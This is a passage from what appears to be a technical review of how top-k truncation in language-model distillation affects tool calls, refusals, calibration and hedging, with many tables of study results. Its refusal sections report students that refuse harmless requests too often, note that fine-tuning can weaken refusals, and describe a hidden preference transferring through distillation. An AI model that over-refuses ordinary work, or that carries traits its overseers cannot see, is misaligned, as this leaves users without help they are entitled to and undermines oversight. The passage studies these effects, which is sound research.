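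Restoring the token at every position cut late calls to 0.7 percent and unwanted calls overall to 3.7 percent. But the student also missed many more of the calls it should have made, and recall fell by 12.4 points. Shen and colleagues point out that the student uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt, so a correction on one affects the other. The tool teacher's weakened push probably contributed too, because this version restored the full downward push but left the upward push truncated, which would tip the student towards too few calls.

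The repair only slightly improved the student's ability to distinguish prompts that need a tool call from prompts that don't. Given one prompt of each kind, the chance that the student gave the tool-call token more probability on the one that needed a call was 96.9 percent before the repair and 97.3 percent after it. So truncation mostly changed how readily the student called tools. Similarly, a model's threshold for saying "I don't know" could change without any change in its knowledge.

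### How far the controls go

Adding any token enlarges the retained set, which might have its own effect. As a placebo, Shen and colleagues added an unrelated token with nearly the same teacher probability as the tool-call token. Unwanted calls fell by only about one point, so a larger set doesn't explain the result. But the student probably gave most of these placebo tokens very little probability, in which case the correction was also much smaller.

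Another control addressed that problem by computing the same loss and push on the logit as the real repair, but applying the push to the unrelated token. It reduced unwanted calls by 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 for the real repair. This is useful evidence, but the control also damaged the student, whose score on a multiple-choice test of when to call tools fell from 66 to 27 percent and varied widely between seeds.

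These results are good evidence that the missing token caused a large share of the unwanted calls in this setup, but they don't show that it was the only cause. When Shen and colleagues kept the original top 32 and only limited the influence of the positions where the two models disagreed most, unwanted calls fell to 9.0 percent, with recall at 86.5 percent. They didn't train a full-vocabulary student, so it is unknown whether one would have avoided the problem.

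The most practical repair adds the student's top 32 tokens to the teacher's. The two lists overlap heavily, so the combined set averaged only 39 tokens, and each training step took 16 percent longer. Training on the combined set restored nearly all of the push in both directions, whereas keeping the teacher's top 256 restored only about half of the downward push. Unwanted calls fell to 7.4 percent, close to the original model's rate, and recall fell by about four points. But on the longer tasks, the student trained this way called a tool on 81 percent of the turns that needed one, down from 93 percent, and got fewer whole tasks right.

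Part of the finding also holds for Llama-3.1-8B, which writes its tool calls as structured text that begins with a single token, a brace followed by a quotation mark. That token was missing from the response teacher's top 256 tokens on all 500 prompts, and its median rank was about 106,000. The distilled Llama student made unwanted calls in 28.8 percent of cases. Adding the student's top 32 tokens cut this to 11.1 percent but also lowered recall from 97.3 to 91.2 percent. Shen and colleagues didn't repeat the exact restorations or the placebos with Llama, so the causal evidence comes from Qwen alone.

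### Three ways this could apply to refusals

The tool-call student too often did something its teacher almost never did. With refusals, people usually worry instead that a student will stop giving the few its teacher gives. Whether truncation causes either problem depends on how often the teacher and student each refuse and which loss the developer uses.

| Loss | Teacher refuses rarely, student should match | Teacher almost never refuses, student refuses too much | Teacher nearly always refuses |
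|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher cut, student not | Pushes refusals towards zero | Corrects the excess | Keeps refusals |
| Both renormalised, teacher's top k | Can't teach the rate | Doesn't correct the excess | Keeps refusals, but may not correct a student that complies |
| Both renormalised, combined top k | Helps only if the student already ranks the refusal highly | Corrects the excess | Keeps refusals and corrects a student that complies |
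| Tail bucket | Gets the tail's total right, not the refusal's share | Corrects the excess | Keeps refusals |
| Sampled from the teacher | Right on average | Corrects the excess | Keeps refusals |

When the first token of a rare refusal falls outside the retained set, truncating only the teacher, as Anshumann and colleagues did, pushes the student's probability of refusing towards zero. Renormalising both models over the retained set doesn't teach the student to refuse either. Combining the teacher's and student's lists worked for tool calls because the student gave the missing token too much probability, which put it on the student's list. This doesn't help when the student has lost the refusal, because the token is then on neither list.

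The same applies when the student alone picks the tokens, as in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026). *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) also lists the overlap between the two models' top tokens as a common choice. The overlap would leave out a refusal that either model ranks low, so it would not correct a student that refuses too rarely or too often.

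Excess refusals are the direct parallel to the tool-call study. Suppose the student opens its answer to a harmless question with "Sorry" 16 percent of the time, while the teacher's probability for that word is close to zero. The downward push on "Sorry" is about 0.16 under full-vocabulary forward KL, and about the same if the developer truncates only the teacher or uses a tail bucket. It is zero if the developer renormalises both models over the teacher's top tokens. So the loss that removes rare refusals also works well against excess ones. *MOPD* (2026), which also distils from several teachers, adds a term that trains the student to match the teacher's actual probabilities on the kept tokens. That term would also push "Sorry" down.

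A single teacher could produce the same imbalance as Shen's pair. Training pushes up "Sorry" on dangerous requests, where it is in the retained set, but nothing directly pushes it down on harmless requests, where it is outside the set. If the habit of refusing spreads from dangerous requests to harmless ones, truncation would make the student refuse too much. This is an inference from the tool-call result, and nobody seems to have tested it.

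An over-refusing student isn't proof of truncation, however. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a loss computed over whole replies. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of a set of benign requests, but the student came to refuse nearly all of them. The whole-reply loss favours opening tokens after which the teacher and student agree on the rest of the reply, even if the teacher rarely chooses those openings. Refusals may often begin with such tokens because they tend to follow stock wording. Losses computed token by token didn't have this problem.

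Firm refusals survive almost any truncation, but keeping a refusal in the retained set is not always enough to teach it. Suppose the teacher gives nearly all its probability to refusal openings, while the student gives them 80 percent and gives the other 20 percent to "Sure". If "Sure" is outside the retained set and the student has the right ratios among the refusal openings, the renormalised loss is zero even though the student starts to comply one time in five. The tool teacher's push, at a seventeenth of its full strength, suggests that this can happen in practice.

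### Where refusals differ from tool calls

In these models, a tool call always starts with the same token, but a refusal can start with "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "I" or many other words, some of which also begin ordinary replies. Truncation can therefore remove "Sorry" without removing the refusal. If "I" is retained because the teacher often writes "I'd suggest", the student can still begin a refusal with "I", and the decision moves to the next word, where "can't" may or may not be retained.

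In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that refuses everything, then distilled only on the 50 tokens whose probabilities rose most consistently as a result. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent, with little change in general ability. So a very small set of tokens can teach refusal if the developer chooses it for that purpose, whereas a top-k rule keeps the teacher's most probable tokens whether or not they matter for refusal.

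The parallel would be closest for a model with a dedicated refusal token. *Information-Theoretic Reliability–Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which the model refuses whenever the token's probability passes a set threshold. If truncation left that token out, the student would have no other way to begin a refusal.

Refusals can also come late, after a polite first sentence or a stretch of reasoning. A developer who checked only the first word after the first-position repair would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. However, *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) cites work showing that the alignment behind refusals is only a few tokens deep, which would make the opening words matter most.

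Training after distillation can also change how often a model refuses. Rath cites findings that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, and that a few hundred well-chosen examples are enough. Developers can also train refusals back in. Either step could outweigh the effect of truncation, so a finished model's refusal rate is weak evidence of the value of k used to distill it.

A student may pick up a behaviour without seeing the tokens that express it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave a teacher a preference for bears and distilled it into a 160-million-parameter student. The student trained on its own text, from which they removed mentions of bears. They truncated only the teacher's probabilities and varied k. The preference transferred at every k they report, which excludes k = 1, a setting that ruined the students' language.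 Transfer was strongest between k = 5 and k = 30. At k = 10, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't end it.

This makes it risky to predict a student's behaviour from one missing token, but it doesn't show that rare refusals survive. Training had made bear-related tokens over a hundred times as common in the teacher's top 10, so truncation kept much of the preference.

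### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to vary k and count how often the resulting students refuse or abstain. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) come closest in *DUET*. They instructed a model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter, then trained the same model to behave that way without the instruction by matching the instructed model's raw logits for its top k tokens. The first results column gives the overlap between the student's replies and the correct answers to 500 Harry Potter questions, so lower means more forgetting. The second gives the overlap on unrelated questions.

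| Tokens matched | Harry Potter answers (%) | Unrelated answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0 | 84.3 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 63.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 74.6 |

The student stopped giving the answers even when it learned from a single token per question, which fits the expectation that firm refusals survive truncation. Training at k = 1 damaged the unrelated answers instead. But a wrong or garbled answer would also have low overlap, so low overlap doesn't show that the student declined. The teacher also declined almost every time, so the experiment can't show what happens to a refusal the teacher gives once in 200 samples.

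Shen and colleagues measured something like abstention, but always with 32 teacher tokens. When none of the available tools fitted the request, the top-32 student correctly made no call 78.2 percent of the time. Restoring the tool-call token at every position raised this to 86.9 percent, and adding the student's top 32 tokens to the teacher's instead raised it to 86.5 percent. A second test offered "cannot answer" as one of four lettered options. When that was the correct answer, the original model chose it 68.1 percent of the time, the top-32 student 51.2 percent, and the student trained with the combined set 58.0 percent. The combined set therefore recovered less than half of the drop. The tool-call token isn't one of the choices in this test, because the answer is a letter.

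## What label smoothing and classifier studies add

Truncation empties the tail of the teacher's distribution. Before language models dominated the field, researchers studied the opposite change in image classifiers, deliberately adding probability to the tail. They measured how this affected a model's calibration and how well other models could learn from that model. Most of their experiments had between 2 and 1,000 possible outputs and none cut the teacher's list, so they aren't direct evidence about a top-100 cache. They are still useful because they separate the calibration of a model's first choice from the quality of its other probabilities.

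### Adding a tail instead of removing one

Label smoothing changes the target in ordinary training, where each example has a single correct answer. It takes a fixed share α of the probability and divides it equally among all K possible outputs:

target_i = (1 − α) y_i + α/K

Here y_i is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the rest. The table applies this formula with α = 0.1 to the five opening words from the cleaning-products example, with "The" as the correct answer, and shows the truncated target for comparison.

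| Token | Teacher | Top 3, rescaled | "The" only, smoothed | Top 3, rescaled, then smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| "You" | 0.20 | 0.222 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| "It" | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Sorry" | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Smoothing only partly undoes truncation. In the last column, the probability of "The" is nearly right again, but "Perhaps" and "Sorry" now have equal probabilities, both too low. With a full vocabulary, both would be close to zero, as in the repair Anshumann and colleagues tried, which spread probability evenly.

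### Correcting an overconfident classifier

Interest in calibration grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the ECE was 4.9 percent for a 5-layer network and 16.5 percent for a 110-layer network. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training picture correctly, which happens early in training, it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. It then remains as confident on new pictures, which it gets wrong more often.

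Dividing all the logits by one temperature, chosen on held-out data, cut the larger network's ECE to 1.3 percent. A more flexible method that fitted a separate factor for each class produced nearly equal factors, so a single temperature could correct most of the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction of its kind.

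Applying a temperature keeps the order of the outputs for any one question, but it can change which of two questions the model is more confident about. This matters for abstention. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.60, with ten alternatives at 0.04 each, and its answer to another question 0.55, with a single alternative at 0.45. At a temperature of 2, the 0.60 falls to 0.28 and the 0.55 falls to 0.53. If the model answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, it will abstain on the first question, even though it was more confident about that one before the temperature was applied.

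Label smoothing gives a similar correction during training. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared the two:

| Task | Possible outputs | ECE, ordinary training (%) | With temperature (%) | With smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 100 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet images | 1,000 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| English–German translation | about 32,000 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

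The translation model is the closest of these to a language model. Smoothing improved its ECE and its translations, but the smoothed model predicted the actual text worse than the ordinary model did at every temperature the researchers tried. So its distribution as a whole was worse, even though its confidence in its top token was about right.

Smoothing helped calibration here because the models were already overconfident. A network that fitted smoothed targets perfectly would give each output 1 − α times its true probability, plus α/K. With α = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, it would assign a probability of 0.54 to a word that is right 60 percent of the time. Smoothing would therefore introduce an error for a teacher that is well calibrated, as Anshumann's was.

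### The dispute over smoothed teachers

Müller and colleagues then used smoothed models as teachers. In their first test, on recognising handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67 percent and its student 0.74 percent. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59 percent, but its student had a higher one, 0.91 percent. The first teacher was trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the second with smoothing instead, so the comparison changed two things at once. In a second test, on a ten-class image set, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

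The proposed reason is that smoothing removes information about wrong answers from the teacher's outputs. An ordinary teacher might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The ratio between those probabilities reflects how that 2 looks. Smoothed training sets the same target, 0.01, for both wrong digits on every image of a 2, so the teacher's outputs differ less from one image to the next. For pairs of classes, Müller and colleagues estimated how much information the teacher's logits carried about which training image was the input. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate fell to little more than one bit, and one bit is just enough to tell the two classes apart.

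Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. They accepted that smoothing erases information, but argued that the loss falls mainly on classes that are easy to tell apart, such as a poodle and a tench (a fish). They also argued that smoothing pushes similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart. On ImageNet, a smaller student scored 71.8 percent with a smoothed teacher and 71.4 with an ordinary one. The gains were larger on a set of bird photographs (78.4 against 77.1), but the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate on that set, which could account for them.

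A year later, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* that both groups were right at different distillation temperatures. Some of their results are below. The ImageNet results are accuracy, and the English-to-German results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Temperature | ImageNet, ordinary teacher | ImageNet, smoothed teacher | Translation, ordinary teacher | Translation, smoothed teacher |
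|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

On ImageNet, smoothing didn't hurt this small student at a temperature of 1, but it did at 2 or 3. They attribute this to the higher temperature moving the teacher's target towards the most similar wrong classes, which makes the student mix up the two poodles again. This explanation fits the digit experiment, which matched logits directly and so behaved like distillation at a high temperature. It doesn't fit the ten-class experiment as well, because Müller and colleagues used their smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1. It also doesn't explain the translation results, since higher temperatures hurt students of both teachers by about the same amount.

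For language models, which developers usually distil at a temperature of 1, the later papers suggest that a smoothed teacher needn't make the student less accurate. But all three groups judged students by whether they gave the right answer. Shen, Liu and colleagues could treat the erased information as unimportant because a classifier doesn't need to know how much a poodle resembles a tench. A rare refusal is similarly unlikely and far from the leading candidates, but a developer may still want the student to reproduce it at the right rate.

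Smoothing also creates one case in which truncation should help. If a teacher perfectly fitted targets smoothed with α = 0.1, about a tenth of its probability at every position would be uniform noise. A student trained on the teacher's full distribution would copy that noise. A top-100 cut would remove nearly all of it, and rescaling would bring the 0.54 in the example above back to 0.60. If truncation lowers the loss, the reason could therefore be that this teacher's tail was bad rather than that tails in general are worthless.

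### Whether distillation is itself a kind of smoothing

Soft labels and smoothed labels both move probability away from the correct answer, and several researchers concluded that distillation works for the same reason as label smoothing. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) describes distillation as an adaptive version of smoothing that should inherit most of smoothing's benefits, including better calibration. If that were true, distillation would protect a student from overconfidence whatever its teacher.

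Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, tested the claim on four text-classification tasks by measuring entropy. Smoothing has to raise a model's entropy, because it pulls every prediction towards an even split. Distillation pulls the student towards the teacher, whose entropy may be higher or lower than the student's would have been. He distilled BERT, a language model from 2018, into a smaller version called DistilBERT. These are the results for a yes-or-no task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing:

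| Training of the small model | Average entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.112 | 81.0 |
| Smoothed labels | 0.690 | 80.3 |
| Distilled from the larger model | 0.055 | 82.0 |

Distillation from the larger model lowered entropy on all four tasks. When Sultan instead trained the larger model on the smaller, less confident one, entropy rose on three of the four. He ran each experiment with a single random seed, but the differences between smoothing and distillation are too large for that to matter much.

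Sultan didn't measure calibration, but his figures show a minimum level of overconfidence. The distilled student's average entropy was 0.055, which on yes-or-no questions means an average confidence of at least 96 percent. It was right 82 percent of the time, so it was overconfident by at least 14 points. By the same calculation, its teacher was overconfident by at least 11 points. Truncation can't have caused any of the student's overconfidence, because two possible answers leave no tail to cut and the student received the teacher's complete distribution. Some of it may come from the ordinary labels, which were also part of the loss.

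The smoothed model was instead underconfident. If the entropies are in nats, as is usual, its entropy of 0.690 is almost the maximum for two answers (0.693), so its average confidence was at most about 54 percent, some 26 points below its accuracy. Sultan chose the amount of smoothing that gave the best accuracy on held-out data, but accuracy did not reveal either model's miscalibration.

### What makes a teacher's probabilities useful

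*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical account of why soft labels help. It starts with an ideal teacher that assigns every answer its true probability. Training on those probabilities gives the same average loss as training on ordinary labels, but the loss varies less from one training set to another with the teacher's probabilities.

If a hedge is the right opening in 0.5 percent of cases, about 37 percent of training sets with 200 similar passages will contain no hedged openings, and about 26 percent will contain two or more, which is at least double the true rate. The ideal teacher assigns the hedge a probability of 0.005 at every passage. This is a good reason to want the tail of a trustworthy teacher's distribution, because ordinary labels estimate rare outcomes worst.

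Real teachers have errors of their own. Menon and colleagues prove that the expected squared gap between the student's training loss and its true loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how much the loss varies between examples and shrinks as the training set grows. The second depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and more data doesn't reduce it. A truncated target is like a slightly worse teacher in this bound, so its error should persist however long the developer trains. Anshumann's top-12 students fit this, since the one trained on ten times as much text was just as overconfident.

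This distance squares the differences, so a missing refusal adds little to it. Dropping a token with probability 0.005 adds only 0.000025 for that token.

In their main experiment, Menon and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 teachers of increasing depth and distilled each into the same 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) also distinguishes a teacher's accuracy from the quality of its probabilities, but argues that the theory doesn't explain why a lower distillation loss should make the student more accurate.

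Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, tested the idea with 17 CIFAR-100 teachers and two students. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92 and 90 percent of the variation in the two students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68 and 56 percent. The teachers also differed in design, so the correlation alone doesn't show that calibration was the cause. In a better test, they divided a teacher's logits by 1.5, which changes its confidence but not its answers, and distilled it again.

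| Teacher and student | Teacher's ECE (%) | Student's ECE (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1, before | 9.3 | 16.9 | 72.7 |
| The same pair, teacher recalibrated | 2.9 | 8.7 | 73.7 |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2, before | 11.2 | 11.1 | 75.3 |
| The same pair, teacher recalibrated | 3.0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |

A student's overconfidence depends heavily on its teacher's, and a developer can reduce it before distillation starts. But calibration didn't transfer fully. The first student's ECE was three times its recalibrated teacher's, and *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis (Huang, 2026), also shows a large teacher and a small student whose calibration differs after distillation.

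Kim and colleagues also measured calibration over all 100 classes, not just the top choice. For the first teacher, dividing the logits by 1.5 reduced top-choice ECE from 9.3 to 2.9 percent but increased the all-class error by about 60 percent. For the second teacher, both errors fell. A correction that improves top-choice calibration, which people usually check, can therefore make the remaining probabilities worse, and a student trained on the full distribution would learn those too.

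### Students that don't copy their teachers

A student may not match its teacher closely, even if the teacher is perfect and provides its complete list of probabilities. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished fidelity, how closely a student matches its teacher, from generalisation, how well it does on new data. They trained students on the teacher's full distribution instead of ordinary labels.

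With a tiny network and simple digit images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of test images. With a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, agreement was far lower, even though the student had the same design as the teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly. Extra training images helped only modestly, and a larger student made little difference. The problem also appeared on ImageNet and on film reviews. A major cause was the training process, since the student didn't match its teacher even on the examples it had trained on.

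These students were sometimes more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if they failed to copy them. That is welcome if the goal is accuracy, but Stanton and colleagues point out that it is a problem for anyone who wants to pass on a property such as well-calibrated uncertainty. Imperfect copying also makes it harder to attribute a missing behaviour to truncation or the student's smaller size, because a student as large as its teacher, trained on every probability, could still lose a rare refusal.

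Agreement can also overstate how much a student learned from its teacher. If one model is right 95 percent of the time and another 75 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent of questions, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a second student, distilled in the same way from an independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the first student's agreement is evidence only that it is good at the task.

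### From 1,000 classes to 100,000 tokens

Some of these findings depend on how many outputs a model has. Suppose a model gives its top choice 0.90 and divides the other 0.10 evenly. At a temperature of 2, the top choice falls to 0.50 if there are 10 outputs, and to about 0.009 if there are 100,000. Real models don't divide the remainder evenly, so the drop is usually smaller, but this effect may be why temperatures that image researchers use routinely did so much damage in translation. Advice about softening a teacher's output in one field needs new tests before it is applied in the other.

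Smoothing also helped less as the number of classes grew. In experiments by Shen, Liu and colleagues, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points with 100 ImageNet classes, 0.46 with 500 and 0.16 with 1,000. It usually lowered accuracy on data sets where a few classes are common and many are rare, an imbalance that is extreme in text.

Müller and colleagues gave two further reasons for caution when they studied translation. Label smoothing pushes a classifier to place its classes at equal distances from one another inside the network. That is possible for 100 classes but not for about 30,000 tokens in a 512-dimensional space, so the erasure they saw in image models can't take the same form. Their translation model also predicted only about 80 percent of its training tokens correctly, whereas image classifiers reach nearly 100 percent. A language model's student therefore also learns from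 the teacher's mistakes on the training text, and the researchers couldn't say whether a teacher trained with or without smoothing would work better.

That gap in training accuracy also affects overconfidence. In Guo's account, a network grows more confident once it gets all its training examples right. A language model trained on each web page once rarely reaches that point, because many continuations are reasonable and the writer's choice among them is unpredictable. The account fits better when developers fine-tune a model repeatedly on a small set of answers. The older results therefore apply better to fine-tuned teachers, such as those in *FIRST*, than to teachers straight from pre-training.

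How people use the output also matters. A classifier reports its top choice, and a translation system searches for a highly probable sentence, so neither is likely to produce anything from the tail. But a chat model often samples, so if it had fitted smoothed targets with α = 0.1 perfectly, about ten tokens in every 100-token reply would be random picks from the whole vocabulary. An image classifier with the same defect could still score well on both accuracy and ECE.

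## What distilled models show about hedging, abstention and refusal

Most of the evidence about stated confidence, hedging and abstention comes from studies that compare a distilled model with its teacher or with the model it started from. These studies measure behaviour that a user would notice, but they weren't designed to isolate the effect of truncation. The differences they found could also come from what the teacher knew, which answers were in the training data, or any other training the model went through.

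### Confidence copied from a teacher that has seen the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a correct solution, while the student sees only the question. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied how this affects stated confidence by asking models to end each answer with a number, such as "Confidence: 0.85".

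A student that solves a problem in three of eight attempts should state a confidence of about 0.375. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, usually followed by a confidence of 1.0, so it puts most of its probability on numbers near 1. The loss covers the confidence number as well as the reasoning, so the student learns to state high confidence without having the solution that would justify it. Zhang and colleagues prove that helpful extra information makes the teacher's success rate higher, on average, than the student's. The proof doesn't involve truncation, so full-vocabulary distillation would have the same problem.

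The two methods tested were SDFT, in which the teacher receives a worked example from the dataset, and SDPO, in which it receives one of the model's own successful attempts. Each cell below gives average confidence, followed by the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.897 (58.7) | 0.972 (48.1) | 0.935 (12.9) |
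| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (32.4) | 0.996 (32.0) | 0.973 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 0.831 (49.3) | 0.882 (43.0) | 0.949 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (36.7) | 0.981 (30.5) | 0.985 (30.5) |

Distillation narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight cases in Zhang and colleagues' table, although they write that it widens the gap. Confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. On the science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0 to 49.1 percent, while its confidence, already close to the maximum, rose by only 7.5 points.

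The students did get worse in two ways. One was in telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and counted how often the correct answer had strictly higher confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this share fell from 39.6 to 8.5 percent after SDFT, because nearly every answer now had a confidence close to 1. It also fell for Olmo on science questions but rose in the other two cases.

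The other case is unfamiliar tasks, where the extra confidence made calibration worse because no large gain in accuracy offset it. When the models were trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, Olmo's accuracy fell from 33.8 to 32.9 percent while its confidence rose from 0.831 to 0.903, and its ECE rose from 49.2 to 57.4 percent. Qwen3-8B's ECE rose slightly, from 58.7 to 59.9 percent.

The teacher's view of the answer can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the models were badly overconfident to begin with. They stayed badly overconfident after reinforcement learning with no teacher, and in three of the four comparisons the model trained this way had a higher ECE than the SDPO model.

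The proposed repair, CaOPD, replaces the confidence number with the student's own success rate. The developer samples several attempts from the student (eight was enough), calculates the fraction that are right, and writes it into both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt. The student learns to give that fraction as its confidence, while the teacher still guides its reasoning.

| Model and task | ECE after SDFT (%) | With repair (%) | Accuracy after SDFT (%) | With repair (%) |
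|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 48.6 | 26.6 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.1 | 22.8 | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 42.9 | 17.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 30.4 | 17.7 | 67.6 | 72.1 |

These are large improvements, but the models are still poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues highlight that the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank to −0.7 points for Qwen3-8B on tool use. But the ECE was 22.8 percent, so the average gap was small because overconfidence on some answers cancelled out underconfidence on others.

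Truncation probably matters little here. The SDPO runs kept 100 tokens per position with and without the repair, so the cutoff can't explain why the repaired students did better. Also, if the model writes numbers one digit at a time, only ten tokens are plausible after "Confidence: 0.", and a top-100 list can hold them all.

### Fewer expressions of doubt during reasoning

Reasoning models write long workings before they answer, with many remarks such as "wait" and "maybe". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often ten such words appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 maths problems. At this stage they did no training and changed only the model's prompt.

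| Added to the question | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its working-out | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the drop is due to shorter answers, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also falls by two-thirds. A teacher given the solution therefore produces fewer expressions of doubt before any truncation.

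Students also expressed less uncertainty after SDPO. Another language model, acting as a judge, counted an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training and 9.2 after SDPO. Reinforcement learning instead raised the average to 24.4. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SDPO also lowered the average entropy per token from 0.378 to 0.248, so it changed more than the wording. In Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, entropy was already low and barely changed (0.100 to 0.099).

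These runs kept the top 100 tokens at each position. Raising k to 256 made no significant difference to training or final performance, although Kim and colleagues don't report hedging separately for the two settings or include a full-vocabulary run. Words like "wait" and "maybe" are so common in these models' reasoning that they should often be in the top 100. The teacher's and student's probabilities also differed more than usual at these words, with a KL divergence at "Hmm" of up to 6.8 times the average. This suggests that the teacher's extra information was the main cause.

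The lost doubt seems to have helped on hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40 percent after SDPO. It also fell, but by less, when Kim and colleagues instead penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning. In chemistry, however, earlier work found that SDPO made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt matters less when the test questions closely resemble the training questions, as they did in chemistry.

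None of this measures calibration. A model that writes "wait" after every correct step hedges more, but its hedges don't indicate where it is likely to be wrong. These words also appear in the reasoning before the answer, and a model can express much doubt there and still state its final answer without qualification.

Kim and colleagues also trained the model on finished text, without any teacher probabilities. They built two sets of 800 correct solutions, one written with an earlier correct solution in view and one without. Training on the unaided solutions lowered AIME accuracy only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 percent, while training on the aided ones lowered it to 20.2 percent. Both sets gave the student one token per position, so the lack of teacher probabilities can't explain the difference. Length might explain it, since the unaided solutions were about six times as long.

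In an earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), six of the same researchers trained models on 800 solutions the models had written with expressions of doubt suppressed. A 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 24 of 30 problems (80.0 percent) to 13 (43.3 percent). All five models got worse, but some of the smaller drops amount to only two or three problems.

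### What a student can learn from text alone

Training on a teacher's written answers is the most common form of distillation when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. This differs from truncation at k = 1, although both give the student one token per position. Truncation always keeps the teacher's most probable token, while sampled text contains each token as often as the teacher generates it.

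Sampling replies from the teacher's full distribution is the random-sampling method from the mathematics section with one draw per position, so it is noisy but unbiased. If the teacher refuses a type of request once in 200 replies on average, 1,000 sampled replies to such requests will contain about five refusals, with a standard deviation of about two.

Developers rarely sample this way. Many use a temperature below 1 or top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose total probability reaches p. Kim and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, following its official documentation. The table shows what those settings would do if used to collect training text from the teacher in the cleaning-products example.

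| Token | Teacher | Temperature 0.6 | Top-p 0.95 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.804 | 0.625 | 0.826 |
| "You" | 0.20 | 0.129 | 0.208 | 0.132 |
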